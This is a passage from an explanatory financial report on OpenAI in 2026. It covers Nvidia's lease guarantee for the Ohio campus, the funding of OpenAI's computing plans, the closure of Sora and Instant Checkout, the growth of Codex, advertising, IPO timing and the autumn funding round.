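This matters even when OpenAI isn't the borrower. A developer has to pay for land, buildings and power equipment years before it receives any rent, so it borrows most of the money. Its lenders depend on the tenant paying rent for as long as 20 years. If they doubt the tenant will survive, they charge more or refuse to lend. Many insurers and pension funds, which are among the largest buyers of long-term debt, hold mainly investment-grade bonds.

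Suppose a developer borrows $8 billion for a data centre. If the tenant has a high credit rating, the developer might pay 5% interest, or $400 million a year. If the tenant is unrated, it might pay 9%, or $720 million, and would have to recover the extra $320 million through higher rent. A guarantee from a stronger company can remove much of that extra interest, because the lenders can then rely on the guarantor if the tenant fails.

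Nvidia helps AI developers secure sites partly for this reason, but it expects large cloud companies to keep securing sites on their own. OpenAI gets some of the same benefit when it rents from Microsoft or Amazon, since those companies can borrow cheaply on their own credit. OpenAI needs a guarantor mainly when it leases from a less established developer.

### The Ohio campus

OpenAI's largest lease is in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy, a developer owned by SoftBank, is turning a former uranium enrichment plant into a data-centre campus. Nvidia (2026) says SoftBank and SB Energy plan at least ten gigawatts of power generation there to support eight gigawatts of computing equipment. At least 9.2 gigawatts will come from natural gas, according to Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026). OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, mostly from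 the existing grid. The rest needs new power plants and transmission lines, so it could easily arrive late.

The campus could cost more than $500 billion including chips. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for the whole project. Nvidia and OpenAI were also discussing up to $350 billion of separate financing for chips, according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026).

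Nvidia's investors disliked the proposed guarantee. The company's shares fell by about 5%, and the yearly cost of insuring $10 million of its debt rose from $40,000 to $82,000, according to an analyst cited in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. On 14 August the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had reduced the guarantee to less than $120 billion and would at first cover only half the project. Three days later Nvidia signed guarantees capped at $105 billion.

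Nvidia's support shrank mainly because the signed guarantees cover only 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, while the original proposal covered all eight. The support for each gigawatt fell by only about a fifth, from about $31 billion to about $25 billion. Nvidia also has an option to support the other 3.75 gigawatts, which at the same rate would raise its total exposure to almost $200 billion. It has no obligation to do so, and the capped amount is far easier for its investors to plan around.

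### How the guarantee works

Nvidia would have to pay only if OpenAI failed to make lease payments or became insolvent and defaulted. Even then, the landlord would first look for a new tenant or a buyer. Nvidia would owe roughly the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and what the landlord recovered:

Nvidia's payment = guaranteed minimum value − amount recovered from a new lease or a sale

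Suppose the minimum value for one building is $10 billion when OpenAI stops paying. If the landlord finds a new tenant whose lease is worth $7 billion, Nvidia pays $3 billion. If the landlord finds no tenant and sells the building for $2 billion, Nvidia pays $8 billion. Nvidia did not disclose the actual minimum values when it announced the deal, although they affect its likely losses more than the $105 billion cap does.

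Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares the guarantee to a car lease in which somebody promises that the car will be worth a set amount when the driver returns it. The comparison helps, but according to Nvidia's quarterly report, the guarantees cover "defined portions of lease and power payments", though not the whole cost of the site. The claim that Nvidia is backing the buildings and not the rent is therefore too simple.

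Each guarantee starts when its lease does, with the first expected in 2028, and the guaranteed amount shrinks as OpenAI pays rent. The guarantee ends after 20 years, or earlier if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating or ends the lease under the lease's own terms. OpenAI therefore has at least one way to end its leases early, though the conditions are unknown. The ratings clause supports the argument in State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) that the guarantee substitutes for a credit rating until OpenAI has its own.

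OpenAI promised to repay anything Nvidia has to pay. That promise is worth little in the worst case, because a company that can't pay its rent probably can't repay Nvidia either. It could still help if OpenAI ran short of cash, missed payments and later recovered.

A bigger problem is that the site might lose value just when Nvidia needs it most. Huang argues that many other companies could use the campus, which will be able to house several generations of chips. But if OpenAI fails because demand for AI is weak, the landlord will have to find tenants for several gigawatts of capacity in rural Ohio while other companies are cutting back.

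Nvidia will supply almost all the chips for the first 4.25 gigawatts, which Huang said could bring in as much as $200 billion, according to Rooprai and Bautzer in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, $200 billion in sales would leave about $150 billion after direct costs, more than the maximum it could owe under the guarantee. But if OpenAI defaulted early, Nvidia might have to pay before it had made most of those sales.

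Huang denies that this is circular financing, and Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* gives the reason: "OpenAI will pay the lease." If it does, Nvidia will never pay anything. But OpenAI may not have been able to get the lease without Nvidia's credit, and it will fill the buildings with Nvidia's chips. The guarantee therefore helps create demand for Nvidia's products even if it costs Nvidia nothing.

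The guarantee also doesn't pay for construction. In August, SB Energy had still not decided how to finance the campus, according to Rooprai and Bautzer's sources. The sources expected it to use loans, possibly bonds, and equity that might come from SoftBank or a stock market listing of SB Energy. SoftBank, which had already borrowed heavily to invest in OpenAI, may therefore have to put up more money for a campus that OpenAI would rent.

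### How much the $122 billion covers

OpenAI's July plan implies average spending of about $171 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. The $122 billion funding round would cover less than nine months of that spending.

The same presentation forecast that OpenAI would use $278 billion more cash than its business brought in between 2026 and 2030. The remaining $578 billion of the computing plan would therefore have to come from sales, after OpenAI had paid all its other costs:

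| Source of money, 2026 to 2030 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales, after paying for everything except computing and infrastructure | $578 billion |
| The March 2026 round | $122 billion |
| Cash that OpenAI held at the start of 2026 | $40 billion |
| New shares or debt | $116 billion |
| Total | $856 billion |

Raising only $116 billion would leave OpenAI with no cash at the end of 2030, so it would need to raise more. By early November, it had received about $11 billion of the $116 billion from its next funding round. If it raised the full $116 billion by selling shares at a pre-money valuation of $852 billion, existing owners would be diluted by 12%. It could borrow instead, but without an investment-grade rating it would probably pay high interest.

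The first row depends on very fast growth. The July presentation projected revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, and OpenAI's latest forecast for 2027 is $105 billion. If revenue grew at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, the five-year total would be about $880 billion. That would leave roughly $300 billion for staff, marketing, Microsoft's share of revenue and everything else.

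If revenue over the five years were 20% below that path and OpenAI kept all its spending plans, it would have $176 billion less. It would then have to raise $292 billion instead of $116 billion, more than twice the size of the March round.

Stan gives one reason the figures might be less demanding than this. OpenAI's forecast of cash use fell from $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, even as its spending plans grew, because partners were financing much of the construction. If the $856 billion includes some of the partners' spending, OpenAI has to cover less of it from sales before 2030. But the partners expect to get their money back, so OpenAI would owe them more rent in the 2030s.

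### Does more computing bring in more revenue?

OpenAI argues that computing largely pays for itself, because more chips let it serve more customers and train better models, which attract new customers. In September 2025, Nvidia quoted Altman calling computing the fuel needed to "drive better models, drive revenue, drive everything".

OpenAI's early growth fits this argument. Friar, its finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Annualised revenue grew at nearly the same rate, from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. But the two would also have risen together if OpenAI had bought more computing because more people wanted to use ChatGPT.

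OpenAI earned roughly $10 billion a year for each gigawatt of computing. Nvidia estimates that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build, so OpenAI would need five or six years of revenue to cover that cost, and longer after paying for electricity and staff. Many of the chips might be out of date by then. OpenAI therefore needs to earn more from each gigawatt, or computing has to become cheaper. Nvidia expects newer chips to produce more from the same site, but competition could lower prices and pass much of that benefit to customers.

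Critics answer that OpenAI is committing to many years of costs while its future sales are uncertain. Danni Hewson, an analyst at the investment company AJ Bell, said the biggest test was whether the investments would "ultimately generate decent returns".

Results since the summer support both sides. OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter, which suggests that customers wanted the extra computing. But its expected cash burn for 2026 rose to $45 billion, about 80% above an earlier forecast, so the growth was costing much more than planned.

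The computing shortage may be easing. Nvidia said in August that customers were using everything it had supplied, but by early December The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If rates keep falling, OpenAI could pay less for capacity it has not yet ordered, but might pay above the market rate under contracts it signed during the shortage. Bernstein thinks these contracts pose little near-term risk to the large cloud companies. It worries more about smaller suppliers that borrow at high interest and need steady tenants. Some of OpenAI's computing comes from such suppliers.

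## The products OpenAI dropped in early 2026 and what it kept

On 24 March 2026, a week before its funding round closed, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora, its video generator, and stop selling products through its own checkout in ChatGPT. It kept ChatGPT's product search and moved chips and staff towards coding tools and business customers.

The closing dates for Sora come from OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, and the API's launch date comes from TechInformed.

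| Product | Launch | What OpenAI ended | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora app and website | December 2024 (first public version), September 2025 (app) | Both, on 26 April 2026 | Research on simulating the physical world |
| Sora API, for developers | 6 October 2025 | All access, on 24 September 2026 | No direct replacement |
| Video generation in ChatGPT | Never launched | The plan, in March 2026 | Image generation |
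| Instant Checkout | September 2025 | OpenAI's own checkout, in March 2026 | Product search and retailers' apps inside ChatGPT |

### Sora

Sora users typed a description and got a short video a few minutes later. They could also upload their faces to appear in the scenes. OpenAI hoped the app would become a social network for AI videos, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Sora topped Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

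Interest faded within months. The number of users peaked at about a million soon after launch and then fell below 500,000, according to data from the web analytics firm Similarweb cited in *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026). ChatGPT had at least 1,800 weekly users for each user who remained.

A person familiar with the matter told Jin and Toonkel that Sora was losing about $1 million a day, or roughly $2 for each of 500,000 users. In-app purchases brought in only $367,000 in January 2026, about $12,000 a day, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*. That figure excludes what developers paid for the API.

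Forbes had estimated a much higher cost of $15 million a day, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later results, because at that rate Sora would have accounted for nearly 40% of the company's cost of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, even though ChatGPT had far more users. The estimate may have described a brief peak, or it may have been too high.

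OpenAI seems to have decided quite suddenly to close Sora. It let developers make longer and sharper videos from 12 March and added an editor to the app on 19 March, as TechInformed reported, five days before announcing the closure. It had also planned to keep selling video generation through ChatGPT, and its researchers were about to train a new model for this when it cancelled the work because of the cost.

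Customers could no longer use Sora after September, but those who had bought Sora credits could spend them on Codex. OpenAI may have kept the model. In October, OpenAI was discussing giving another company access to it. The Sora research team moved to "world simulation", training models to predict how physical objects behave in order to improve robots.

### Disney's agreement

Disney was Sora's most prominent partner. In December 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced a multi-year deal that would let Sora users make videos with more than 200 Disney characters. Disney also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and become a major customer. The deal used stock warrants instead of a cash licence fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

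Disney had been preparing to use Sora widely. Bob Iger, then its chief executive, said in February that Sora videos would soon appear on Disney+. The company also expected to get a protected business version in the spring, which selected executives could use for marketing campaigns and special effects. Jin and Toonkel reported that many Disney executives learned of Sora's closure less than an hour before the public did.

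No money had changed hands by then, according to Axios' source. Heath (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, described the agreement as a handshake deal. If so, Disney had never formally committed the $1 billion that the companies had announced. Losing it hardly affected OpenAI's finances, since it was less than 1% of the round that closed a week later. Disney said it respected the decision, and it was soon discussing other AI tools with more than a dozen companies.

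### Buying inside ChatGPT

Instant Checkout let people buy products without leaving a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI launched it for American users with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy and planned to add merchants that use Shopify's online shop software, according to TechInformed. The payments company Stripe worked with OpenAI on the system. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that merchants had to supply detailed product data in a form ChatGPT could use.

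Few merchants joined Instant Checkout. Shopify has millions of merchants, but its president said on 3 March 2026 that only about a dozen were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*.

Shoppers were reluctant too. Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout since November 2025. Its conversion rate there, the percentage of shoppers who buy, was about a third of the rate among people who clicked through to Walmart's website, according to Albu (2026), in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) put the rate for the feature as a whole at under 1%, compared with an industry average of 3% to 4%.

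OpenAI's staff noticed that people researched products in ChatGPT but didn't use it to pay, according to a report by The Information cited in Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026). OpenAI therefore kept product search and improved it on the day it announced the end of Instant Checkout. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) describes new side-by-side comparisons and photo-based searches, available to both free and paying users. Target, Best Buy and several other large retailers were already supplying their product data.

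The shops and payment firms therefore lost much less than Disney did:

- Shopify's merchants still appear in ChatGPT's results, and buyers pay on the merchant's own site through a browser inside the app.
- Walmart built an app within ChatGPT where customers can link their accounts and use Walmart's own payment system.
- Instacart, a grocery delivery company, was the only retailer with direct checkout in its ChatGPT app in mid-March, according to Shopifreaks. Etsy had no timetable for an app.
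- Stripe still passes merchants' product data to ChatGPT.

It was still possible to buy some things inside ChatGPT, but the retailer now ran the sale.

### Why OpenAI made the cuts

OpenAI attributed the end of Sora to a shortage of computing power. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* quotes a spokesperson who mentioned growing demand for computing power. Another spokesperson told Jin and Toonkel that the company was giving computing power to whatever produced the most long-term economic value.

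OpenAI was weeks from finishing a new model, code-named Spud, and needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. Some OpenAI researchers, who could see how the company divided its chips between teams, had been surprised by how many went to Sora.

A shortage also explains why OpenAI would close a product that made up only about 1% of its operating loss. Suppose a group of chips costs $10,000 a day to run and makes videos that bring in $1,000, for a loss of $9,000. If the same chips could serve businesses that would pay $15,000, using them for Sora leaves OpenAI $14,000 a day worse off. The reported $1 million daily loss therefore probably understates what Sora cost the company.

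The API's closing date, six months after the announcement, is consistent with this explanation because OpenAI gives developers at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. Closing the app a month after the announcement freed some chips much sooner.

Low usage also mattered, and it better explains the end of Instant Checkout, since processing a payment takes very little computing. OpenAI said the feature lacked the flexibility it wanted to offer merchants. That fits Walmart's experience but leaves out that few people were buying.

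More users would have increased Sora's losses, because each video cost more to make than it earned. Low use still mattered, because a popular app might have been worth the expense, as ChatGPT's free version is. OpenAI could have shown advertisements or sold subscriptions to a large audience. Its continued work on its image generator, which also uses scarce chips, supports this. By September, people were making more than 3 billion images a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

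Competition from Anthropic partly explains where OpenAI moved its resources. Anthropic's Claude Code was winning over software engineers, and OpenAI lagged in selling AI that carries out tasks at work. A week before the closures, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). In April the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in the coding and business markets, as summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

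The Journal also described the cuts as part of a refocusing before a possible stock market listing, which OpenAI was then considering for late 2026 (quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment*, 2026). A company about to publish its accounts has good reason to drop an unprofitable product. Axios added that closing Sora removed a source of copyright and safety disputes. For example, users had made videos of public figures without permission, and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate had complained about videos of him.

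The evidence for this explanation is mostly circumstantial. OpenAI did not mention a listing in its public statements about the closures, and it kept other products with serious legal risks. Families were suing it over ChatGPT's alleged role in users' self-harm, and AI agents that act on people's behalf could lead to new kinds of claims.

These explanations are compatible. The chip shortage was probably decisive for Sora, and weak sales were decisive for Instant Checkout. OpenAI would have had reason to drop both products even if it had no plan to go public.

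### Codex, business customers and the superapp

Codex grew quickly in the weeks around the closures. It had more than 2 million weekly users on 31 March, five times as many as three months earlier. *The next phase of enterprise AI* (Dresser, 2026) reported 3 million by 8 April. Sacra reported that OpenAI's coding and work products together had 20 million weekly users by mid-August, although that total covers more than Codex.

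Dresser, the chief revenue officer, said OpenAI's business strategy had two parts. The first, the Frontier platform, would connect AI agents to a company's data and control what each agent could do. Oracle, Uber and the insurer State Farm were among the early customers, and consulting firms such as McKinsey and Accenture were helping companies install it. Employees would do their work in the second product, the "superapp".

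OpenAI announced the superapp along with the funding round. It was to combine ChatGPT, Codex, web browsing and other agents. For example, an employee preparing a sales report could use one program, instead of three, to find the figures online, write code to analyse them and draft the text.

OpenAI expected that improvements to its models would reach every user through one product, and that people who used ChatGPT at home would find it easy to adopt at work. If the second expectation was right, the free version would help OpenAI sell to businesses. This is plausible, but a large consumer audience was not essential, since Anthropic had a much smaller one and was selling more to businesses.

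In June, OpenAI was rebuilding ChatGPT itself as the superapp, with agents, coding and outside apps such as Booking.com and Canva, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026). The merger was still incomplete in September, at least in name. OpenAI's finance chief listed ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex as separate products in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026). She also reported 2.5 million business customers.

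OpenAI also cut some tools for developers. In June it said it would close Agent Builder, a tool for designing agents, and Evals, a service for testing models' performance, on 30 November. It also began to phase out the service that let developers train customised versions of its models. OpenAI was therefore trying to sell fewer separate products, as well as dropping unprofitable consumer ones.

Businesses' share of OpenAI's revenue rose faster than the company had predicted. In March it was just over 40%, and OpenAI expected it to reach half by the end of 2026. It had passed half by mid-August, according to Sacra. In early November, OpenAI's president said businesses supplied most of the revenue, Landymore reported.

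This happened while consumer revenue was also growing. The estimate below uses OpenAI's monthly revenue of $2 billion in March and about $4.2 billion in September, and assumes that businesses supplied exactly 40% and then 50%:

| | March 2026 | September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | $0.8 billion | $2.1 billion | About 160% |
| Consumers and advertisers | $1.2 billion | $2.1 billion | About 75% |

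The closures can't explain much of this growth. OpenAI released several new models over the same months, and no published figure shows how many chips it moved from Sora to Codex.

### Advertising

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Landymore noted that Altman had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort". The ads appear in the free and cheaper versions, so they bring in some money from people who would otherwise only add to OpenAI's costs.

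The system chooses an ad to suit the conversation, so someone planning to renovate a kitchen might see one for tiles. Depending on the country and the user's settings, it can also draw on their wider use of ChatGPT. OpenAI promised in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that it labels ads clearly, that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers can't see private conversations.

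OpenAI's annualised advertising revenue passed $100 million in less than six weeks and reached $1 billion by 31 August. In May the company opened a service where small businesses could buy ads directly. By the end of August it was selling ads in more than 40 countries to tens of thousands of advertisers.

Ad revenue rose tenfold in about five months but was still small. At $1 billion a year, it came to about $1 per weekly user and roughly 2.5% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of $40 billion.

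Advertising also gave OpenAI a way to make money from shopping without processing the sale. A person who compares running shoes in ChatGPT and then buys a pair on a shop's website pays OpenAI nothing, but a shoe company may pay to appear beside the comparison. Advertisers can use the same kind of product data that merchants supply for search. OpenAI did not present ads as a replacement for Instant Checkout, but they suit the way people were already using ChatGPT.

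### Retreat or change of priority?

OpenAI had been one of the leaders in video generation, but it left the field while Google and xAI continued, as The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* pointed out. The newsletter article *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* argued that the company gave up its lead because video attracted fewer paying subscribers than coding and business tools and cost too much to train and run. OpenAI's continued video research for robots may prove useful, but it doesn't provide a product for Sora's former customers.

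For consumer products as a whole, "change of priority" is more accurate. ChatGPT grew from 900 million weekly users in March to 1.2 billion in November, and OpenAI kept investing in images, product search and ads for those users. It dropped two consumer products that few people used or paid for, and focused on selling to customers who would pay more.

Sora had not returned by early December, but it might do so under another company. Bill Peebles, who had led the project, founded a video startup with Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa. In October OpenAI was discussing a deal to take a stake in the startup in return for letting it adapt Sora and sell it to filmmakers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). The two sides had not settled whether the startup would get the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.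 With the weights, the startup could run Sora on its own chips, and OpenAI could profit from the model without using its own computing power.

OpenAI has brought back buying through its own payment system, in a different and very limited form. On 13 November it launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. A user can ask an AI agent to buy something, and the agent pays on the shop's website without seeing the actual card number. The user must approve each purchase and pass a security check, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

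The new design avoids one of Instant Checkout's main problems, because shops can accept the payments with their existing systems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), shops still have to make sure their websites don't block AI agents and their fraud checks recognise legitimate purchases. It is less certain that shoppers want to buy this way. OpenAI first offered the wallet only to American subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, so its early results may be a poor guide to how most of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week would use it.

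## The plan to list on the stock market and the round of autumn 2026

When OpenAI closed its March round, many investors expected it to list on the stock market before the end of 2026. By December the expected date had moved to the first half of 2027. In the meantime, OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had received about $11 billion.

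### How a company goes public

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time and lists them on a stock exchange. In the United States this takes several months, and outsiders see no official documents for most of that time. Anthropic, which completed the process in 2026, announced its confidential filing a week before OpenAI did, according to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI makes move to go public one week after rival Anthropic*.

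| Step | What happens | Anthropic's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Draft S-1 | The company sends the SEC a confidential description of its business, finances and risks | Announced on 1 June 2026 |
| Review | SEC staff ask questions and the company revises the draft | June to October |
| Public filing | The company publishes the S-1 | 26 October |
| Road show | Managers present the company to investors, and banks collect orders | 10 November at the earliest |
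| Pricing | The company and its banks agree on a price, usually the evening before trading | Probably 18 November |
| Trading | Anyone with a brokerage account can buy the shares | 19 November |
| Lock-up | Employees and earlier investors can't sell, often for 180 days | Until about mid-May 2027, if it lasts 180 days |

A 2012 law opened the confidential stage only to smaller companies, known as "emerging growth companies", and the SEC's staff extended it to all IPOs in 2017, according to Linklaters' *SEC expands confidential submission options for registration statements*. Deloitte's *D.9 Proxy/Registration Statement Filing and Review Process* explains that companies like it because they can answer the SEC's questions while watching the market, and can delay or cancel the listing without public scrutiny.

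The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* requires a company to publish its S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show. If OpenAI goes ahead, investors will be able to compare the draft it submitted confidentially in June 2026 with the final version. They will normally see its correspondence with the SEC only after the shares start trading, because the staff release their comments and the company's answers no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Securities and Exchange Commission expands nonpublic review process for draft registration statements*.

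The price depends on the orders the banks collect. Suppose a company offers 10 million new shares at $18 to $20 each. Investors order 30 million, so the company and its banks raise the price to $21. If the shares open at $25 the next morning, the company still receives $210 million, and the gain goes to the investors who bought at $21.

A listing would also turn the preferred shares that SoftBank and Amazon bought into common shares. Both investors would lose their liquidation preference but could sell their shares on the market once any lock-up ended.

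The lock-up stops thousands of employees and investors from selling at once and pushing down the price. Its length is set by contract. If OpenAI listed on 30 June 2027 with a 180-day lock-up for all its earlier investors, those who bought in the March 2026 round could first sell on the exchange in late December 2027, almost 21 months after they invested.

### What a public S-1 would add

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from leaks. An S-1 would replace many of the leaked figures with ones the company and its directors are legally responsible for.

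| Subject | What outsiders know now | What an S-1 would normally include |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, losses and cash | Leaked accounts for 2024 and 2025, and unnamed sources for 2026 | Audited annual accounts and recent quarterly results |
| Sales through partners | Annualised revenue of about $50 billion or $70 billion, depending on the method | The accounting method OpenAI uses |
| Computing contracts | Announced totals, mostly without cancellation terms | Firm purchase obligations and the main terms |
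| Series C shares | The parts of Amazon's letter that Amazon published | Voting rights, liquidation preference and conversion terms |
| Ownership | Percentages from October 2025 and some investors' own accounts | Every owner of more than 5%, and the holdings of directors and top managers |
| Deals with investors | Press releases and investors' filings | Payments to and from large shareholders |

The listing date affects how much financial information investors would have. If OpenAI went public in the spring of 2027, it would generally need audited accounts for 2026, so investors could check whether it had reached its forecast revenue of $35 billion.

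The S-1 would still leave some gaps. Companies have to attach their most important contracts, but they can remove confidential terms, as Amazon did with its letter. They also rarely include forecasts, partly because buyers in an IPO might sue over them, so OpenAI's prediction of $105 billion in revenue for 2027 would probably not appear. After the listing, OpenAI would have to report its finances regularly, as ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026) noted.

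### How the expected date moved

OpenAI never announced a listing date, and the idea that it would go public in 2026 came from press reports. When the March round closed, the Wall Street Journal reported that investors expected an IPO by the end of the year, according to Wealth Professional's *OpenAI’s mega raise tests how much AI hype money can buy*. The same day, investingLive's *OpenAI lands record $122 billion raise ahead of expected blockbuster IPO* (2026) cautioned that the timing depended on the market and on OpenAI.

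In May a jury rejected Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had strayed from its original mission, which removed a legal obstacle to a listing. On 8 June OpenAI confirmed that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft S-1. It announced this because it expected the news to leak, according to OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). It had not decided on timing and warned that "it may be a while", because some of its plans, which it did not name, would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. The statement cited Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering if it gives only a few basic facts.

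Reuters had reported that OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion and might list as early as September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). A September listing would have been fast, since Anthropic took more than five months to go from its confidential filing to its first day of trading.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told staff in August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", according to CNBC. On 12 September Altman told Fortune, "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public." *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round to tide it over* (Wheatley, 2026) described Altman's comment as an apparent retreat from Friar's remark, but the two statements are consistent because Altman had ruled out only 2026. Altman also said he wanted to "get our feet under us" first, according to *OpenAI valuation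 could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026).

OpenAI's current target is to list in the first half of 2027, according to a Financial Times report of 1 December. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) said the listing had previously been expected in 2026. Anthropic took 24 days to go from its public filing to its first trade. If OpenAI takes as long, it will have to publish its S-1 by early June 2027 to meet the target.

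The delay did not cost OpenAI any of Amazon's money, because Amazon had already paid in full by the end of July.

### The autumn round

Investors started the talks. In mid-September the Financial Times reported that large investors had discussed putting money into OpenAI at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion and pointed to demand for Codex and its newest models. By the end of the month, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

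| Date in 2026 | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | Not reported | $1.2 trillion offered, at least $1.5 trillion wanted |
| Late September | $30 billion sought | At least $1.4 trillion |
| 22 October | Up to $30 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| 30 October | About $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| 6 November | About $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion |
| 1 December | Up to $20 billion sought, about $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion |

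Reports differ on the valuation OpenAI first sought. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) gives $1.5 trillion, while the Financial Times gives at least $1.4 trillion. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's opening position was $1.5 trillion and it then put a price of $1.4 trillion to investors.

People involved in the deal described the round to CNBC as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO. A bridge round is a sale of shares meant to fund a company until it lists, so OpenAI doesn't have to repay the money, unlike SoftBank with its bridge loan. One person told Bloomberg that the money could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters, and another use was buying more companies. OpenAI had more than $100 billion at the end of September, so it was not raising money to stay in business.

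In early October OpenAI was talking to the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and to BlackRock. OpenAI had set the price itself, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*. Some investors objected to the price. On 22 October OpenAI was offering shares at a lower valuation of $1.25 trillion and wanted signatures by the end of the following week, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*.

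On 30 October, the day of the deadline, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its target to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments. According to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026), investors from the United Arab Emirates were likely to be the largest backers, and OpenAI would get an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. Like the March round, this one combined investment with a deal for compute.

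OpenAI took the money in stages, starting with a first close, in which a company completes the sale to investors who are ready and keeps the round open for others. By 6 November about $11 billion in cash had reached OpenAI's account, and people familiar with the deal expected the rest within weeks, according to Bloomberg's report as summarised by 杨 (2026) in *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元*. In March, by contrast, OpenAI had announced the $122 billion before investors had paid all of it.

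OpenAI did not raise the rest on time and extended the deadline with about $9 billion still to find. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reported on 2 November that the company had secured about $11 billion, and the Financial Times gave the same figure on 1 December. OpenAI may have won further commitments in those four weeks, but no report shows any.

### Was $1.25 trillion pre-money or post-money?

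CNBC reported that the $1.25 trillion valuation excluded the new money, making it a pre-money figure. 凤凰网's summary of that report, *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), also calls it pre-money. But according to HedgeCo.Net, the Financial Times described the figure as post-money.

The $1.25 trillion valuation was more probably pre-money. If it had included the new money, OpenAI's existing shares would have been worth $1.22 trillion when the target was $30 billion and $1.23 trillion after the target fell to $20 billion. OpenAI would have been raising its share price slightly while investors were pulling out. With a fixed pre-money valuation, the share price stays the same however much the company sells. This also suits OpenAI's plan to offer shares to wealthy individuals later at the same valuation. The Financial Times may have used "post-money" loosely, or OpenAI may have changed the terms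 between the two reports.

The difference between the two readings is only 1.6% for a $20 billion round. Choosing the wrong March figure for comparison causes a much bigger error:

| Comparison | Apparent rise |
|---|---|
| $1.25 trillion pre-money with March's $852 billion post-money | 47% |
| $1.23 trillion pre-money, if $1.25 trillion was post-money, with $852 billion | 44% |
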